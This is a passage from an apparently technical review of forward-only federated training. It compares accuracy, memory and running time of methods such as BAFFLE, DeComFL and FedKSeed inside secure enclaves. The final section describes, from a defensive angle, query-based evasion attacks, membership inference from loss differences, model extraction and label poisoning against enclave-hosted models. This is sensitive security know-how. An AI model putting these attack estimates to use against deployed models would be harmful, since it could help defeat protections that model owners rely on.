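Feng and colleagues simulated clients with three kinds of data. In the even case, 10 clients had similar mixtures of images. In the uneven case, 100 clients had different mixtures of classes. In the third case, 40 clients had photographs or drawings of household objects from the OfficeHome collection, each client with only one of its four visual styles. They fine-tuned the final layers of the public MobileNet described earlier for OfficeHome and trained the other networks from scratch.

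| Data and network | Clients' data | $K$ | Forward-only | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet | Even | 500 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, WideResNet | Even | 500 | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Even | 1,000 | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Even | 1,000 | 58.6% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Even | 1,000 | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Uneven | 1,000 | 43.4% | 51.2% |
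| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Uneven | 1,000 | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| OfficeHome, MobileNet | Different styles | 500 | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The CIFAR-100 figures count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses.

Forward-only training was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation. Uneven data made both methods less accurate, but did not consistently widen the gap between them. For the WideResNet, the gap grew from 3.7 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 7 points on CIFAR-100. Using more perturbations made forward-only training more accurate. With the WideResNet and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy rose from 52.3% at $K=200$ to 58.6% at $K=1{,}000$. But backpropagation also did poorly in these tests, partly because the networks were small and the training was short, whereas Kim and colleagues' federated CIFAR-10 model reached 93%.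 The table therefore does not show how far forward-only training would fall behind on a stronger network.

The accuracies also depend on changes to the basic method. The most important is comparing each perturbed loss with the unperturbed loss, $\ell(w+\delta)-\ell(w)$, instead of testing both $w+\delta$ and $w-\delta$. This *forward difference* is less exact when the loss curves, but it covers twice as many directions with the same number of forward passes. With LeNet on MNIST and $K=100$, it reached 87.3%, against 76.0% for the two-sided version in the published algorithm. The supplement to *BAFFLE* argues that the two versions give the same estimate in a network with no nonlinear steps. Its algebra omits a term containing the product of two layers' perturbations, but that term is tiny when $\sigma$ is $10^{-4}$.

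Replacing ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, with a smoother one called Hardswish also raised LeNet's accuracy on MNIST, from 81.6% to 87.3%. ReLU's slope changes suddenly at zero, and a perturbation can push a value across that point. Averaging the weights over recent steps added about 2 points.

### Returning numbers and returning updates

All the accuracies in the table come from a mode in which clients return whole model updates. For each batch, the client calculates $\hat g$ and updates its own copy of the weights. It uploads the result after a full pass over its data, and the upload is as large as in federated averaging.

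The abstract of *BAFFLE* describes the other mode, in which clients return a set of numbers. Feng and colleagues show training curves for this mode on MNIST and CIFAR with even data, and describe the accuracy as comparable to backpropagation. They give no results for this mode on uneven data or OfficeHome. They moved to whole updates because sending numbers after every batch takes many more rounds of communication.

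Comparing the paper's method with FedZO, an earlier forward-only method, by number of rounds overstates the difference in computation. The paper reports 95.2% accuracy on MNIST after 20 rounds, against 83.6% for FedZO after 1,000, but each of the 20 rounds contains a full pass over the client's data with hundreds of perturbations per estimate.

A client that trains for a full pass over its data doesn't have to upload the weights. With plain gradient descent, its update is a sum of perturbations, each multiplied by a number. The server can generate the perturbations from the seeds, so the client only has to send the numbers. If the client processed 50 batches with 500 perturbations each, it would send 25,000 numbers, or 100 kB, instead of 1.2 MB. Later methods for language models use this approach.

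### Computing cost

Feng and colleagues estimate that their method needs about $K/5$ times as much computation as backpropagation, or 100 times as much at $K=500$. They estimate that a backward pass is equivalent to two ordinary forward passes, or five on hardware that speeds up forward passes.

That estimate counts $K$ forward passes, but the published algorithm runs $2K$, so on the same assumptions it would take 200 times as long as backpropagation. On hardware without the speed-up, one backpropagation step takes about as long as three forward passes, so 1,000 forward passes take about 333 times as long. A phone that trains for one minute per round with backpropagation would therefore need roughly 3.3 to 5.5 hours per round with forward passes alone. Running several passes in parallel would shorten this, but a small enclave may not have enough memory.

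Feng and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning MobileNet with 20 perturbations takes only four times as much computation as backpropagation. But in their OfficeHome experiments, accuracy was 56.9% with 20 perturbations, compared with 67.0% with 500 and 70.1% with backpropagation.

### Fine-tuning language models with a shared record of seeds

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) applied the method to language models, using little more memory than a model needs to make predictions. It also discusses a variant, *forward-mode differentiation*, which calculates the exact slope along a perturbation in one forward pass. This avoids choosing $\sigma$, but it uses more memory than plain forward passes and requires software that can compute derivatives.

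*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) traces the later federated versions from FedZO and FedMeZO, which use forward-only estimates in federated averaging, to DeComFL and FedKSeed, which send seeds and numbers in both directions between client and server.

DeComFL, from Li and colleagues, lets clients take several local steps without their models drifting apart. Suppose two clients both hold a weight of 3 and try the same direction. One measures a slope of 4 and the other a slope of 2. With a step size of 0.05, the first client moves to 2.8 and the second to 2.9, and each can measure further slopes from its new position. Both then return to 3 and upload their slopes. The server averages their first slopes to get 3, and every client uses that average to move from 3 to 2.85. Because the clients update the model themselves, the server doesn't need to store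 it.

The table compares DeComFL with federated averaging on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Two of the eight clients took part in each round, and each gradient estimate used 10 perturbations.

| Task | Federated averaging | DeComFL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 90.4% | 90.8% | −0.4 |
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 83.9% | 75.7% | 8.2 |
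| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 65.7% | 64.2% | 1.5 |
| WIC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 65.8% | 56.1% | 9.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 66.1% | 60.9% | 5.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 63.8% | 62.5% | 1.3 |

The gap averages about 4 points but varies greatly between tasks. On WIC, DeComFL did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computation because it converges slowly, and that they did not address differences between clients' data.

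A client that has missed many rounds also has many steps to replay. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers a federation in which each of 50 clients takes 200 steps per round for 30 rounds. Replaying all 300,000 steps for a model with 3 billion weights would take a client more than 60 hours on an Apple M2 chip.

Their method, FedKSeed, limits this by reusing a fixed pool of seeds, usually 4,096 of them. If clients use one seed three times and measure slopes of 4, −1 and 2, the server records only the total, 5. A returning client starts from the original model and moves once along each direction:

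$$w = w_0 - \eta\sum_j a_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the direction generated by seed $j$ and $a_j$ is its total. The client never has to apply more than 4,096 changes, however long the training has lasted.

In each round, the client and server exchange 17,988 bytes, which include the 4,096 totals, one seed that generates the whole pool, and the results of the client's 200 steps. With federated averaging, they would exchange about 5 GB for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

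Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights to follow instructions and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. The scores measure how closely its answers match reference answers.

| Test | Backpropagation, all weights | Backpropagation, LoRA | FedKSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 27.9 | 28.1 | 29.8 |
| Dolly-15K, more uneven data | 34.3 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
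| Dolly-15K, more even data | 34.0 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

Surprisingly, estimated gradients did better than exact ones. This may be partly because clients using backpropagation made one pass over their data, whereas FedKSeed's clients took 200 steps. Fitting the training tasks less closely might also have helped the model with new tasks. These results are good evidence that forward-only training can produce a useful model, but weaker evidence that it is better than well-tuned backpropagation.

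### Why fine-tuning needs fewer perturbations

DeComFL used 10 perturbations per estimate on a network more than 4,000 times as large as Feng and colleagues' WideResNet. By the $\sqrt{n/K}$ formula, the error would typically be about 11,000 times as long as the gradient. Fine-tuning can still work if most of that error points in directions where the loss hardly changes.

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $H$ the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A step along the exact gradient changes the loss by about

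$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\, g^{\top}Hg.$$

The first term is the benefit of moving downhill. The second is the usual penalty for moving too far where the loss curves upwards. If the step uses an estimate from one random perturbation instead, the expected change is about

$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\left(\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H + 2\,g^{\top}Hg\right).$$

The benefit is the same, but the penalty now includes $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the loss curved equally sharply in every direction, this sum would be $n$ times the largest curvature, and the steps would have to be about $n$ times smaller. The sum is much smaller if the loss is almost flat in most directions.

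The *effective rank* $\kappa$ is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest. Suppose a network has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.001 in each of a million others. The sum is 1,100, so the effective rank is only 11. Li and colleagues prove that the number of rounds depends on $\kappa$ instead of $n$ when $\kappa$ is low.

The DeComFL paper has only indirect evidence because $\kappa$ can't be calculated for a large model. DeComFL fine-tuned a model with a billion weights within thousands of rounds, which would be hard to explain if the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights. The paper's proof covers only one local step per round. The paper also reports an error in FedMeZO's earlier proof, which claimed to cover several steps.

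Qin and colleagues attribute FedKSeed's ability to work with only a few thousand seeds to an earlier finding that fine-tuning can succeed when the weights may move only within a random space of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions. In tests of FedKSeed, using fewer than about 1,000 seeds reduced the quality of the model. Using more than about 4,000 brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, because each direction then received fewer measurements.

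These explanations depend on starting from a good pre-trained model, so they give less reason to expect that a large network could learn from scratch with 10 perturbations per step.

### Reducing the noise further

Later methods try to get more out of each forward pass. HiSo, by several of the DeComFL researchers, uses information about the loss's curvature to converge faster. *SMELL* (2026) perturbs only the small LoRA matrices, which reduces $n$, and runs each forward pass on only selected parts of a long text.

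*Towards Fast LLM Fine-Tuning Through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (Mi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing better directions to test. The method uses trial perturbations to find the main directions of the gradient for each weight matrix, then draws its perturbations from the small space those directions span. If it keeps eight directions for the rows of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and eight for the columns, it perturbs 64 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It refreshes the directions periodically as training changes the model.

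Compared with other forward-only methods, this improved accuracy by up to 6% on classification tasks and needed up to 81% fewer steps. The tests did not involve federated learning, where every client would need to use the same directions. The clients could calculate those directions from the shared record of seeds and slopes, with some extra work. Mi and colleagues also say that forward-only fine-tuning is often slower and less accurate than backpropagation, so the problem remained in late 2025.

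### Hybrid schemes

A server with plenty of memory can run backpropagation on part of the model and leave the client with forward passes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HO-SFL*, give the client the first layers of the network and keep the rest on the server. A training step works like this:

1. The client runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, together with the correct answer.
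2. The server completes the forward pass and runs backpropagation through its own layers. It updates those layers and sends back $\lambda$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the client's activations.
3. The client perturbs its weights, runs its layers again, and multiplies the change in the activations by $\lambda$. This gives the approximate change in the loss without another message to the server.
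4. The client repeats this for a few perturbations and uploads one number for each. The server averages the numbers across clients, and the clients update their layers from the averages.

In the earlier single-weight model, $w=3$, $x=2$ and $y=5$. Suppose the client holds the weight and the server calculates the loss. The client sends the activation 6, and the server returns a gradient of $2(6-5)=2$. Raising the weight by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2, so the loss should rise by about $2\times0.2=0.4$. Dividing by 0.1 gives 4, the correct weight gradient.

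The clients estimate gradients only for the first layers, so the error depends on the number of weights in those layers, not in the whole network. Chen and colleagues used two perturbations per step for language models. The table shows their results for fine-tuning a language model with 1 billion weights using LoRA, with the same number of training examples for each method.

| Task | Forward-only on clients and server | Hybrid | Backpropagation on clients and server |
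|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| RTE | 49.1% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| WSC | 36.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

On a question-answering test with an 8-billion-weight model, the hybrid scored 0.939 and backpropagation 0.941, so the hybrid nearly eliminates the accuracy gap in these tests. WSC is a poor test, though. The forward-only method scored exactly 36.5% on it with three different models, which suggests that each model gave the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would have scored 63.5%, more than either the hybrid or backpropagation scored on WSC.

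The forward-only method was far less accurate on SST-2 than DeComFL was with a model of similar size. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues stopped training after 80,000 examples. That limit is reasonable for comparing efficiency, but forward-only training needs many steps to average out its noise. The size of the accuracy gap therefore depends partly on how much computation the clients can do.

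The hybrid arrangement also hides the later layers from the client without an enclave. But the server receives activations and correct answers, from which it could try to reconstruct the client's data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A malicious client that can read the first layers can also run backpropagation from $\lambda$, the gradient that the server returns, to get the exact input gradient for an evasion attack. In the single-weight example, it would multiply 2 by the weight, 3, to get an input gradient of 6. To prevent this, the client would have to run its layers in an enclave and receive $\lambda$ there in encrypted form.

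## Does forward-only training fit inside an enclave?

Forward-only training needs little more memory than making predictions, so it should fit in any enclave that can run the model. But no published system appears to have run forward-only federated training inside a real enclave. The evidence that it would fit comes from memory measurements on GPUs and from enclaves that make predictions or train by backpropagation.

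### What a forward pass keeps in memory

MobileNet, the largest network in the *BAFFLE* experiments, has 13 million weights, which take 52 MB as 32-bit numbers. A forward pass needs those weights plus the input and output of whichever layer is running. An early layer that turns a photograph into 32 maps of 112 by 112 values would output 401,408 numbers, or 1.6 MB, so a batch of 32 photographs would need 51 MB. A forward-only client can avoid needing that 51 MB by running the photographs one at a time and adding up the losses. Backpropagation can also run them one at a time, but it has to keep a running total of the gradients, which takes another 52 MB.

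Storing a perturbation would also take 52 MB, so the client generates it from the seed whenever it needs it. In the earlier single-weight model, the client adds 0.1 to the weight, raising it from 3 to 3.1, and measures the loss. It then regenerates the same 0.1, subtracts it twice to reach 2.9, and adds it once to get back to 3.

Memory use is this low when clients return loss differences. In their accuracy tests, Feng and colleagues use whole-model updates, which require each client to store an estimated gradient as large as the model. *When Foresight Pruning Meets Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2024) reports the same extra memory. MobileNet would then need 104 MB before activations, more than the 90 MB enclave that Feng and colleagues cite. The client could avoid the extra memory by keeping only the seeds and loss differences, but it would have to regenerate every perturbation to update its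 weights.

Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, give formulas for language models. Let $M_w$ be the memory for the weights and $A$ the memory for the activations of all $L$ layers. With plain gradient descent,

$$M_{\text{backprop}} = 2M_w + A, \qquad M_{\text{forward}} = M_w + \frac{L'}{L}A,$$

where $L'$ is the number of layers whose activations the software holds at once, ideally 1. The 2 is there because backpropagation stores a gradient for every weight.

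For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights and a text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), the formulas give about 57 GB of memory for backpropagation and 14 GB for forward-only training. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them cuts the backpropagation figure to about 32 GB. If the program also discarded each layer's gradient right after using it, backpropagation would need about 19 GB, so it might take only about a third more memory than forward-only training. The gap widens with longer texts. At 32,768 tokens, Katti and colleagues put backpropagation's memory use at 25 times that of forward-only training without recomputation and about 5 times with it.

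They also measured memory use on a graphics processor, where forward-only fine-tuning of a model with 4 billion weights took 12.5 GB and backpropagation on a model with 0.6 billion took 24.0 GB. The larger model was also more accurate on yes-or-no questions (82.0% against 78.2%). This suggests that forward-only training could also be used to fit a better model into the same amount of enclave memory.

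### What the BAFFLE measurements show

Feng and colleagues ran the forward passes one layer at a time on a GPU and measured memory use. Their table gives a range for forward-only training because its memory use rises and falls during a pass.

| Network | Images | Backpropagation | Forward-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR | 1,680 MB | 67–174 MB |
| WideResNet | CIFAR | 1,878 MB | 75–196 MB |
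| MobileNet | CIFAR | 2,041 MB | 102–217 MB |
| LeNet | OfficeHome/ImageNet | 2,527 MB | 86–201 MB |
| WideResNet | OfficeHome/ImageNet | 3,425 MB | 94–251 MB |
| MobileNet | OfficeHome/ImageNet | 5,271 MB | 121–289 MB |

Forward-only training's peak memory use was 5–11% of backpropagation's. But an enclave has to accommodate the peak, and all six peaks exceed both 90 MB and the 168 MB that *Citadel* (2021) reports for the most expensive SGX machine on Microsoft's cloud at the time. An SGX enclave could still have run these programs by swapping, but more slowly.

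The figures probably reflect the overhead of general-purpose software more than the memory an enclave program would need. LeNet has about 27,000 weights, which take 0.1 MB, yet the table lists at least 67 MB for running it and 1,680 MB for training it by backpropagation. Feng and colleagues mention that PyTorch alone can take 1 GB. Ait Messaoud and colleagues trained a LeNet with three times as many weights, by backpropagation, in about 3 MB of TrustZone memory. The numbers in both columns would therefore be smaller for a program written for an enclave, and the ratio between them could change a lot.

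The OfficeHome experiment trained only MobileNet's final layers, and backpropagation doesn't need to store the activations of the frozen layers below them. If the 5,271 MB is for training the whole network, as its size suggests, the memory saving in that experiment would have been much smaller.

As an example of a smaller footprint, Feng and colleagues cite 64 MB for MobileNet, a figure from Truong and colleagues' work on making predictions in an enclave. That would fit in 90 MB, but not in the 3–30 MB of the TrustZone studies. The figure also excludes any memory that training adds, such as for generating perturbations.

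The appendix to *BAFFLE* sketches an enclave version that loads the data and model into secure storage, loads the training code through a trusted component, and then runs it in an isolated kernel. Feng and colleagues report no test of this design. The appendix also repeats the main text's claim that backpropagation needs at least 5 GB and cites the same source, but it attributes the figure to VGG-16, while the main text attributes it to MobileNet, a much smaller network.

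### Loading one layer at a time

If the weights don't fit in the enclave, it can keep them encrypted in ordinary memory and load one layer at a time. It decrypts each layer, perturbs it, runs it and wipes it before loading the next. Peak memory is then the largest layer plus that layer's input and output. If one layer is too big, the enclave can split its weight matrix into blocks of rows, because each output value depends on only one row of the matrix.

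The drawback is that the enclave has to decrypt the entire model again for every pass. On a recent Arm board, decrypting 8 GB of weights takes about 0.9 seconds, so MobileNet's 52 MB would take about 6 milliseconds. With 500 perturbations and two passes for each, decryption would add about 6 seconds per batch. Reading the weights from the board's fast flash storage for every pass would add another 26 seconds per batch.

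An enclave with a little spare memory can decrypt the model less often by running several perturbed copies of each layer before loading the next. With ten copies at a time, it decrypts the model a tenth as often but has to hold ten sets of activations. Backpropagation can also load layers one at a time, but it needs each layer again for the backward pass and has to store or recompute the activations.

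### A complete enclave client

The published algorithm puts only the loss-difference calculation in the enclave. As written, the client receives the seed and adds the secure-aggregation mask outside it, so the device's owner would see both the perturbations and the unmasked results. A client that is meant to hide the model should do both inside:

1. *Attestation.* The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in its signed statement. Once the server has checked the statement, it uses that key to set up an encrypted channel.
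2. *Weights in.* The server sends the encrypted weights, the seed and a round number. The operating system can store and deliver them but can't read them. The enclave decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them or substituted an older version.
3. *Local data in.* An ordinary app passes examples and correct answers to the enclave. The enclave copies them into its own memory before it starts, so that the owner can't change an example between the two passes that it compares.
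4. *Perturbed passes.* The enclave calculates the loss differences. It generates each perturbation one layer at a time and discards each piece after use.
5. *Numbers out.* The enclave adds the masks, encrypts the results for the server and releases them.
6. *Update.* The server combines the clients' numbers. It sends either new weights or the averaged slopes, and in the latter case the enclave updates its own copy.

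The following values should never appear outside in readable form:

| Value | What the owner could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, perturbed or not | Copy the model and compute any gradient |
| Activations | Work out a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs |
| Individual losses | See how close an altered input comes to fooling the model |
| Seeds together with loss differences or averaged slopes | Learn about the weights, or rebuild the fine-tuned model if its starting point is public |
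| Decryption keys and masks | Read the server's messages or unmask the client's results |

The owner can still see how much encrypted data passes in and out, and when.

### Running large models in TrustZone

The enclave in this design need not be as small as those in the early TrustZone studies. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran language models with up to 8 billion weights entirely inside TrustZone. They used a 16 GB Arm board and 8-bit weights, which took up 7.9 GB for the largest model.

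Permanently reserving 8 GB for TrustZone would leave too little memory for other apps, so TZ-LLM borrows it when needed:

1. The enclave asks the ordinary operating system for a block of memory next to the one it already holds.
2. The operating system loads the next layer's encrypted weights into that block.
3. The hardware closes the block to everything outside, and the enclave decrypts the weights.
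4. Meanwhile, the enclave runs the layers that are already loaded.
5. Afterwards, the enclave wipes the memory and returns it, last layer first. It can keep the early layers so that the next prediction starts sooner.

TZ-LLM also gives the enclave access to the board's neural processing unit (NPU). The NPU's ordinary driver has about 60,000 lines of code, too much code to trust with access to the model. Wang and colleagues put only about 1,000 lines in the enclave, enough to start a job and collect its result, and left scheduling and power management outside. With the NPU, the model processed its prompt 12.5 times faster than with the processor alone.

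When both systems loaded the model from storage, TZ-LLM took 5–28% longer on average than an unprotected system to produce its first word, and then generated text 1–5% more slowly. A forward-only client would run the same model many times in a row, so most of the loading would happen only once. Sharing the NPU with ordinary apps accounted for only about 2–3% of the time to the first word. If training behaves similarly, the enclave itself should slow each pass by only a few per cent.

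However, Feng and colleagues used perturbations of around 0.0001, and an 8-bit weight can't change by so little. So the enclave would have to store the perturbation separately, at higher precision, and add its effect to each layer's output.

### The cost of perturbing the weights

*Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) also keeps perturbations separate from the weights, but to save time. Common forward-only programs rewrite every weight four times per step to add the perturbation, reverse it, restore the original weights and apply the update. For a model with 14 billion weights, moving them through memory for these rewrites took much longer than the forward passes.

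Their system, Infer-ZO, leaves the main weights alone. It builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, so a layer's output becomes

$$W^{\pm}x = Wx \pm \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt r}\,U\left(V^{\top}x\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the perturbation and $r$ is the number of columns in each thin matrix, usually 2. The system accumulates the updates in the same form, much like a LoRA adapter.

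This, together with a more efficient way of packing short texts into a batch, cut the time per step from 911 to 98 milliseconds. In a separate comparison, a training step took 93.0 milliseconds, 1.16% longer than the 91.9 milliseconds for the same forward passes without training. Across 15 models, training added between about 2% and 10%. All of these tests ran on graphics processors without an enclave.

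The method would suit an enclave well. The NPU could multiply by the fixed 8-bit weights while the processor handled the thin matrices at higher precision, and the server would need to send the large model only once. However, each perturbation explores a more restricted set of directions, although Li and Ding found that accuracy stayed close to that of an earlier method with the same restriction.

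Thin matrices also need far fewer random numbers, which can be slow to generate on small devices. In *Perturbation-efficient Zeroth-order Optimization for Hardware-friendly On-device Training*, Tan, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that perturbing one attention layer of a 7-billion-weight language model takes about 67 million normally distributed numbers. Generating them took 11.9 seconds on an Arm Cortex-A53, a small, low-power processor, while a programmable chip could run the layer itself in about 2 milliseconds.

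At that rate, one perturbation of MobileNet's 13 million weights would take 2.3 seconds, and 500 perturbations per batch would take 19 minutes. A modern phone should be much faster. With thin matrices of two columns, the attention layer would need only about 65,000 random numbers, and even the small processor could generate them in about 12 milliseconds.

Another method, PeZO by Tan and colleagues, reduces computation by reusing a small pool of random numbers. It repeats the pool across the weights, and the pool size doesn't divide evenly into the size of a layer, so the pattern shifts. PeZO also replaces normally distributed numbers with uniform ones, which are easier for hardware to produce. This swap alone reduced accuracy on film reviews from 93.1% to 49.5%, no better than guessing. When PeZO also scaled the uniform perturbations to the typical length of a normal one, accuracy was 92.9%.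 In federated learning, the server and every client would need to build the same pool.

### How long would a round take?

A forward-only client that tests $K$ perturbations in both directions needs roughly

$$T = 2K f s + K r_\delta$$

for each batch. Here $f$ is the time for one forward pass outside an enclave, $s$ is the enclave's slowdown, and $r_\delta$ is the time to generate one perturbation.

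*A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) provides realistic values for $s$ on servers. Three clients trained image classifiers by ordinary backpropagation for 100 rounds. For ResNet-18 (11 million weights) on CIFAR-10, an Intel TDX enclave increased the total time from 70 to 78 minutes, or 11%. Encrypting the network traffic as well increased it to 86 minutes. In earlier tests on older machines, SGX increased the time from 121 to 216 minutes, or 79%. Almost all of that increase came from Gramine, the software that lets ordinary programs run in SGX. Training with Gramine took 213 minutes even without the enclave.

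The table applies these slowdowns to a job that takes one minute by backpropagation outside an enclave. As before, a backpropagation step counts as three forward passes. The estimates also assume that forward passes slow down as much as training did and that generating random numbers takes no time.

| Training method | No enclave | TDX, 11% slower | SGX with Gramine, 79% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
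| Backpropagation | 1 minute | 1.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Forward-only, $K=20$ | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Forward-only, $K=500$ | 5.6 hours | 6.2 hours | 9.9 hours |

The number of perturbations clearly affects training time much more than the enclave does. On a slow processor, generating random numbers could have an even larger effect. If the one-minute job had 50 batches, generating 500 perturbations of MobileNet for each batch would take the Cortex-A53 about 16 hours.

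The *TZ-LLM* measurements allow a rough estimate for a large language model in TrustZone. The board's processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight model, so with the NPU one forward pass should take about 13 seconds. In Qin and colleagues' FedKSeed method, each client takes 200 steps per round. With two passes per step and one 512-token text per pass, a round would take almost an hour and a half. A phone could run a round overnight while charging, but the method needs many rounds, and larger batches would take proportionally longer.

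### What remains of the advantage when enclaves hold gigabytes

Saving memory is a weak reason to use forward-only training on servers, where enclave memory is no longer scarce. Casella's clients trained by ordinary backpropagation inside enclaves, even with the Adam optimiser, which uses a lot of memory. Forward-only training would not have helped them, and it takes many times as long.

For larger models on servers, the problem is computing power. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) observes that most widely available enclaves run on the main processor, so full-scale training inside them is often impractical for models that rely on graphics processors. It proposes having an ordinary graphics processor calculate the gradients while the enclave checks a sample of the results. This makes cheating harder but doesn't hide the model, because the graphics processor needs the weights. Forward-only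 training would make the shortage of computing power worse.

The lower memory use of forward-only training still matters on phones. Wang and colleagues put the memory limit for current phones at 24 GB, which the enclave has to share with everything else. By the formulas from Katti and colleagues, forward-only training of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would just fit for a short text, while even careful backpropagation would take up most of the phone's memory. But an operator could use backpropagation to train only a LoRA adapter on top of compressed weights, recomputing activations to save memory. That might fit too, and would probably need far fewer steps. The memory advantage of forward-only training is more certain for long texts, and for small devices whose makers still limit an enclave to a few megabytes.

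On phones with an NPU, speed may be a better reason to use forward passes. These chips are built to run models forwards. *FwdLLM* (2023) reports that a pair of forward passes on a phone's NPU was 19.5 to 27.5 times faster than computing one gradient by backpropagation on its main processor. At that rate, 20 pairs would take about as long as one backpropagation step, or slightly less. TZ-LLM lets an enclave use the same kind of chip, with a small added delay. With 500 pairs, though, each step would take about 18 to 26 times as long as backpropagation on the main processor.

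## What can an attacker still do through the enclave's inputs and outputs?

Even if a phone can run the whole model in an enclave that nobody can break into, the phone's owner still chooses the input data and may see some of the outputs. The server also learns something about the owner's data from every report it receives, so each side still has a way to attack the other.

### What the owner can see

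In the complete enclave client described earlier, only encrypted messages leave the enclave during training. The owner can enter any example but never sees the model's response, so they can't use trial and error to refine an attack. The published *BAFFLE* algorithm is less strict because the client adds its masks outside the enclave, where the owner can read the loss differences before masking.

The loss differences for a single example scatter around zero, and their typical size is $2\sigma$ times the length of the gradient. An owner who sees 500 of them can estimate that length to within about 3%, even without knowing the perturbations. Training records tend to have shorter gradients than unseen records, so the owner could use the estimate for membership inference. Misclassified inputs tend to have longer gradients, so the owner could also search for one by repeatedly adjusting an image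 to lengthen its gradient.

Feng and colleagues argue that existing inference attacks would not work directly on their method because those attacks need confidence scores, but they concede that an attacker could design one that uses loss differences. Encrypting these differences for the server would stop the owner from using them.

Encryption can't hide a model's outputs once people use it. A keyboard has to show its suggestions and a photo app has to show its labels, so the device's owner has black-box access to the model.

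### Evasion by queries

As the single-weight model showed, finite differences can also estimate the input gradient. An attacker who can't see the loss can instead use the probability the model gives to the correct class.

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. Testing an increase and a decrease in each one takes 6,144 queries per attack step, or 122,880 for a 20-step attack. If the enclave takes 10 milliseconds per prediction, the 20-step attack takes about 20 minutes.

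Random directions take fewer queries. With 50 of them, each step takes 100 queries and the whole attack takes 2,000. By the earlier formula, the error in each gradient estimate would be about eight times as long as the gradient. Feng and colleagues successfully trained a network of 300,000 weights with 500 perturbations, even though their error was about 24 times as long as the gradient. An input usually has far fewer values than the model has weights, so attacking a model with forward passes is easier than training it that way.

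*Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (Gong and Li, 2025) lists adversarial attacks as a standard use of zeroth-order methods. One attack it cites, by Ilyas and colleagues (2018), shows how much the type of output matters. The attack aimed to make an ImageNet classifier give a particular wrong label, which is harder than getting it to make any mistake at all. It took a median of 11,550 queries with access to the classifier's probabilities, but it took about 2.7 million with only the top label. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is about two minutes versus seven and a half hours. Newer attacks, and attacks that accept any wrong label, can need far fewer queries.

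An enclave can therefore slow an attacker down by returning only the top label and limiting the number of predictions. With a limit of 1,000 a day, 2.7 million queries would take more than seven years. But a keyboard makes more than 1,000 predictions a day in normal use, and an attacker with many phones can divide the queries among them because every phone runs the same model.

### Substitutes and copies

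An attacker can also compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. This needs no queries, so encrypting the outputs doesn't prevent it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the outsider attacked this way and had much less success after adversarial training.

Queries make transfer more reliable because the attacker can prepare a hundred candidates on the substitute, then test each one on the target with a single query to find those that work. Even an attacker who sees no outputs can sometimes test candidates on the target, for example by sending spam and checking whether it arrives.

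An attacker can extract a copy of the model in the enclave by running many inputs through it, recording the outputs, and training a new model to reproduce them. The copy can be exact if the original is very simple, such as the earlier layer with a single weight.

Recovering the exact weights of a deep network is much harder. MobileNet has 13 million weights. A prediction over 1,000 classes gives at most 999 independent probabilities, so the attacker would need at least 13,000 predictions to have as many equations as unknowns. The attacker would then have to solve those equations. A top label carries about 10 bits of information, so recovering 13 million arbitrary 32-bit weights would take at least 42 million labels.

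However, an attacker doesn't need the exact weights if an imitation gives the same answers. The imitation's accuracy depends on the task, the attacker's data and the number of queries. In the tests of AegisGuard described earlier, it reached only about 39% when the enclave hid the whole model, but an attacker with more queries or better data could do better.

Extraction would also be easier if the attacker could read the loss differences. With 500 perturbations, each example would give the attacker 500 numbers that depend on the weights, instead of one label.

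### Poisoning with false data and false numbers

An enclave cannot check whether the owner has labelled an example correctly. In the single-weight model, the correct example is $x=2$, $y=5$, and the loss difference is 0.80. If the owner enters $y=8$ instead, the loss is 3.24 with the weight at 3.1 and 4.84 at 2.9, a difference of −1.60. The server will then raise the weight when it should lower it, even though the code has run correctly.

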